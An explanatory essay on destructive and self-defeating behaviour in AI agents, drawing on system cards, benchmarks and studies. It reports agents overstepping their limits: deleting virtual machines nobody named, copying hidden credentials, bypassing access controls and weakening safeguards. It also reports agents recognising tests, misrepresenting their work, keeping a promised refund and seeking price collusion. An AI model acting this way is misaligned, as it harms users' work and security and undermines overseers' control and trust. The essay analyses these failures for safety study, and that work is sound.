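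The clearest example of self-defeating behavior under simulated danger comes from Pokémon games, where players collect creatures and use them to fight. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes what happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro's creatures were low on health. The model wrote repeatedly that it had to heal them or escape. That was a sensible aim, but its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and it stopped using its pathfinding tool for long stretches, which made it harder to reach safety. Google calls this "agent panic", but the report relies on impressions from watching the game and does not measure how often it happened. The model may also have been repeating its own recent text, which by then was full of the same warnings.

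*PokeLLMon* (2024) reports a similar problem in an earlier Pokémon agent, which often switched creatures on consecutive turns to avoid fighting a powerful opponent. Each switch takes up a turn, so the opponent can keep attacking while the agent does no damage. The agent switched this way more often when it reasoned step by step before choosing, and less often with a method that made its choices more consistent.

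## Do more capable AI models take fewer destructive actions?

Newer AI models generally take fewer destructive actions, but this is largely because developers have trained them not to. A *destructive action* here means deleting or overwriting data or work that the user wanted to keep. Some more capable models have been worse than their predecessors. The newest agents also do much more work and have access to more systems, so the total damage can grow even if each action is safer.

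### Training agents not to overwrite work

Most of the evidence comes from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI had noticed that its agents were more likely to destroy data when a user edited files while the agent was working. For example, an agent might mistake the user's edit for an error and restore the old version, deleting the user's work.

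OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the agent's reinforcement learning. This user kept making edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent was rewarded if it finished without undoing the user's edits. OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on OpenAI's test of whether agents avoid destructive actions, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, puts the starting score at 66% and points out that, at 88%, the agent still failed to avoid the damage in 12% of cases.

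A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test. After a long session, the agent had to undo its own changes but keep the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) extended the results to the next model:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Kept the user's work in hard clean-ups | Undid its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
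| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on the clean-ups. It had learned not to undo a user's edits while it was working, but this did not help it separate its own changes from the user's afterwards. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 on the clean-ups too, and the score for keeping the user's work rose from 0.08 to 0.53, while the score on the first test hardly changed.

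This pattern suggests that much of the improvement came from specific training. General ability may also have helped, since an agent must keep good track of a long session to know which changes are its own. If the score is the share of tests in which the user's work survived, even GPT-5.5 lost some of that work in more than 40% of the hard clean-ups. OpenAI chose these tests to be difficult, so the figure does not measure how often users lose work in practice.

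### Avoiding damage by doing nothing

An agent can avoid destroying files by never touching them, so a score for avoiding damage is only a proxy for being a safe and useful assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a second score that counts only the attempts in which the agent both avoided overwriting data and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes; Sol was the largest and Luna the smallest.

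| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided it and finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the larger ones did better on both scores. But Sol, OpenAI's flagship when it came out in July 2026, overwrote data more often than the older GPT-5.5, with a failure rate of 17% compared with 12%.

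Sol made up for this by finishing 53% of the tasks in which it did no damage, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5 (the second score divided by the first). The two models have the same combined score, but a user would probably not see them as equally good. The user can retry an unfinished task, but may never recover a file if the agent overwrites the only copy.

The decline may partly reflect a change in instructions rather than a less careful model. OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without those instructions, because it also wanted the model to work more independently. If GPT-5.5 still had the extra instructions in this comparison, they explain some of its advantage. Customers would still have faced the higher risk, since OpenAI released Sol without the instructions.

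### The wrong virtual machines

OpenAI found a more serious problem when it used Sol for its own engineering. One employee gave the model permission to delete three remote *virtual machines*, simulated computers running on a larger one. When Sol could not find machines with those names where it was looking, it chose three others without asking. It ended programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

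If Sol's goal was to do what the user wanted, deleting machines the user hadn't named was self-defeating. Sol could have avoided the damage by asking one question. But training might have taught it to treat a finished clean-up as success, in which case deleting other machines would have served its goal. OpenAI's explanation fits the second interpretation slightly better. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to both overeagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

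Another of OpenAI's examples shows the same overeagerness without any deletion. A job could not read its files in cloud storage, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorized this. Sol may have achieved what the user wanted that day, but it also created a security risk.

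OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 and Sol by having both continue records of real internal coding work from the same points. Another model simulated the computer systems' responses, and a monitoring model rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and Sol took none.

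Sol and GPT-5.5 both rarely took level 3 actions, but Sol took them more often. OpenAI suspects this was partly because Sol was more persistent, especially when it was set to reason for as long as possible. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. A less persistent agent would have been more likely to report that it couldn't find the three machines.

### GPT-6 Astra

The next flagship was more capable and safer in most tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, using a similar simulation. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

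These flags cover much more than deletion. In the four examples OpenAI published, Astra used a secret credential without permission, weakened a safeguard on software releases, bypassed an application's access controls, and gave an automated helper more permissions than it needed. None of these actions destroyed data. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI also tested for destructive actions more directly in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and project management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but a model could always finish them safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval.

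| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any bad outcome, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any bad outcome, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, had the highest rate of destructive actions in this test, though by a small margin. It had done better than Terra and Luna in the overwriting test. Whether a more capable model is safer can therefore depend on the test, even within one model family.

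### How much does a zero prove?

An agent with no failures in n independent attempts could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. OpenAI's *dots*, always-on agents powered by Astra, had no failures in 151 tasks in one test. If their true failure rate were 2%, this would still happen about one time in 20.

Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. In one OpenAI test, models had to break into a designated computer system. This was extremely difficult, but they could cheat by attacking an easier system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the easier system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did.

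The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, sometimes creating false identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra had learned to avoid one forbidden target but still needed a more explicit rule about others.

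Astra often considered, correctly, that these systems might be simulated, so it might have been more careful with real ones. Recognizing a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed such suspicions, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so these suspicions do not explain the improvement, though Astra may have had others that it did not write down.

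Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### Is it capability or safety training?

New models usually differ from old ones in both ability and training, so a falling failure rate could be due to either or both. Comparing GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation as Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol partly separates the two, because GPT-6 Sol was not clearly more capable. OpenAI found it about as good at cybersecurity, slightly worse at debugging research code and worse at writing code for AI chips.

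But it behaved much better. On 50,319 simulated coding tasks, it received 42 serious flags, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. In the hacking test, it never attacked the easier system, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 59.6% of its attempts at this version. GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often on coding tasks designed to elicit dishonesty. This is good evidence that training can make a model safer without making it more capable overall.

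Astra had a slightly lower rate of serious flags than GPT-6 Sol (0.063% versus 0.083%), so greater capability may have reduced the rate further. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of tasks and the models' training probably differed too.

Capability should help an agent that is already trying to be careful, because the agent has to understand what a command will delete, remember which files belong to the user and find a safer way to finish the task. Failures at these steps probably explain part of Luna's low score for avoiding overwriting.

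But capability also helps an agent get around obstacles. In another of OpenAI's tests, a warning or an access restriction blocked the agent's first approach. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. A weak agent might have stopped at the first error message because it could think of nothing else to try. Greater capability helps an agent comply with restrictions if it treats them as part of its goal, but otherwise makes it better at evading them. Experience has similarly mixed effects on human professionals, removing some biases and leaving others.

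Anthropic's record with Claude also suggests that a model can behave better on average and still pose more risk. The company described Claude Mythos Preview (2026) as its best-aligned model so far but also the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version went wrong in only 0.3% of cases in Anthropic's test of destructive actions. The analysis suggests that the model was trying to do what users wanted but sometimes treated safety measures as obstacles to work around.

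*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same system card, gives three reasons for the higher risk. A more capable model can do more harm when something goes wrong, especially if it is very good at hacking. It tends to use complicated methods that are harder for people to check. People also have an incentive to supervise it less. A 0.3% failure rate in a more capable model could therefore be more dangerous than a higher rate in a weaker model that people don't trust with important work.

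### Do smarter models fail more randomly?

An AI model that deletes the wrong virtual machine may be acting on a consistent habit or making something closer to a random slip. A habit is easier to guard against because people can learn to expect it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance* is the part that changes. They defined *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

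variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The smaller model's estimates average 97, with a variance of 3. Its squared bias is 9, so its total error is 12 and its incoherence is 3/12, or 25%. The larger model's estimates average 99, with a variance of 1. Its total error is 2, but its incoherence is 50%. The larger model has lower bias and lower variance, but a larger share of its error is unpredictable.

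A rise in incoherence therefore reflects a change in the kind of mistakes a model makes, and doesn't show that it makes more of them. Failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting, in all the tasks and models the researchers measured. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were often equally or less coherent on hard ones.

Models may be less consistent when they reason for longer partly because those questions are harder. But they were also less consistent when they happened to reason for longer than usual about the same question. Raising their overall reasoning setting made them slightly more coherent, so these findings don't establish that reasoning itself makes models less consistent.

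In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate an optimizer taking steps towards a target. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned what the optimizer was aiming for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If large language models develop in the same way, they may understand what users want well before they can be trusted to do it every time.

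The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but their tests used much shorter tasks than many agents now perform. Some failures, such as Sol's persistence, are also consistent enough for developers to notice and train against.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance, which works well for answering questions. If four out of five attempts at a sum agree, the fifth is probably wrong. An agent can choose a command the same way, by drafting several and running only the one that most of the drafts agree on. It has to compare the drafts before it acts, because if it runs all five and one deletes a database, the other four won't restore it.

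### Running a vending machine

Many tests are too short to show whether an agent can look after something valuable for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model has to order stock by email, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. Each task is easy, but the model has to keep doing them all well.

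Among the first models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it had started with.

Some of the failures were clearly self-defeating. Models forgot orders, or assumed goods had arrived before they had, and then reacted to the confusion instead of checking. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, although the simulation had no way to do this. When the daily fee continued, the model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It could have kept the business going by waiting for the delivery and restocking the machine.

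Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which a model's memory filled up, even though the models could keep only part of a long run in memory. The breakdowns may instead have started when a model made one small mistake and then treated it as a fact in everything that followed.

Later models were much better at staying in business. In late 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version that simulates a full year, again starting with $500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800 on average, Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,500 and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the two versions have different rules. Even the best of these models made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

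Here greater capability reduced self-defeating behaviour, but it did not make the models better for everyone else. Opus 4.6, which had been told to maximize its money, promised a customer a refund and then did not send it, because keeping the money would increase its balance. It also tried to get competing models to agree on higher prices. Like the owner of the dye works, it advanced its own goal at other people's expense.

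### Why rarer failures can cost more

An agent that becomes safer per action may still become more likely to cause a disaster, because people give it more to do. Suppose an older agent has a 0.1% chance of destroying something with each action and takes 1,000 actions on a project. By the earlier formula for repeated independent risks, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

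A newer agent is ten times safer, with a 0.01% chance per action, but takes 20,000 actions on a larger project:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 = 86%

The newer agent is more likely to destroy something because the number of actions grew faster than the failure rate fell. The failure rate would have had to fall twentyfold to keep the risk at 63%.

Suppose a company gives an agent 2,500 coding tasks in a year, and the rates from OpenAI's simulation apply. By the same calculation, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would halve the average number of serious flags, from about 3.4 to 1.6, but would reduce the chance of at least one only from 97% to 79%. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from what customers do, so the rates may not apply to customers.

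These figures assume that failures are independent, which is rarely true. Failures may come in bursts, as when an agent misunderstands one instruction and deletes ten files in a row. If the newer agent's failures always came in tens, it would still destroy two files per project on average, but the chance of losing any would fall to about 18%. Many customers may also use the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once and concentrate the damage in a few very bad days.

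Risk can also grow as an agent works. OpenAI gave its dots a series of related tasks in which the limits on what they were allowed to do kept changing, often without notice. The agents exceeded those limits in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with 12. If each task carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over 12. The higher figure might be partly chance, but it would also be expected if agents gradually confuse what each task allows. None of these violations was severe, and the agents did better on the longer series when OpenAI set how much reasoning they should use.

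The cost of a failure depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose the older agent can edit only one folder, and a mistake there costs $1,000. The newer one can also delete cloud storage and backups, so its average mistake costs $50,000. Multiplying the number of actions by the chance and cost of a failure gives the expected loss:

Older agent: 1,000 × 0.001 × $1,000 = $1,000

Newer agent: 20,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $100,000

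The newer agent also does 20 times as much work, so it is fairer to compare the loss per action, which is $1 for the older agent and $5 for the newer one. If each action is worth $20 to the company, and the company could survive a bad year, the newer agent may still be a good choice. The loss would then result from a risk the company took knowingly.

Developers also have commercial reasons to encourage more use. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Astra's successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and promised that customers could get more done within their usage limits. As use grows, the failure rate per action has to keep falling for the total number of failures to stay the same.

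### Limiting the damage

Requiring human approval before destructive actions can reduce the risk even without a better model. Gadget Review's *‘I Violated Every Principle’*, an article about AI agents that caused disasters in working systems, recommends making this approval mandatory. Its examples include the database deletion by Replit's assistant.

OpenAI's workplace tests support the recommendation. With a confirmation policy, a rule about when to ask, the measured rate of destructive actions fell to zero for all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the least capable. In these tests, adding the policy reduced destructive actions as much as replacing Sol with Astra did.

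Asking for confirmation can also cause problems. If an agent asks about every file, people may start approving requests without reading them. The agent may also ask simply to put off the work. OpenAI tests for such unnecessary requests. A sensible policy would have the agent ask only when an action is hard to reverse or when the instructions don't match what it finds, as with the missing virtual machines.

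Monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor Astra, and the internal version of this system can alert people who can stop the work. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, which makes monitoring harder. This matters less for obvious destruction, because OpenAI found that the actions alone are usually enough to detect it. But an alert can't restore a file if it arrives after an agent has deleted the only copy.

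Backups and restricted access limit the damage from mistakes even if the agent never improves. By default, OpenAI's coding agent can edit only the files in the current project and has no network access. If the newer agent in the example had worked under similar limits and a mistake had still cost $1,000, its expected loss would have been $2,000 instead of $100,000, with the same failure rate.
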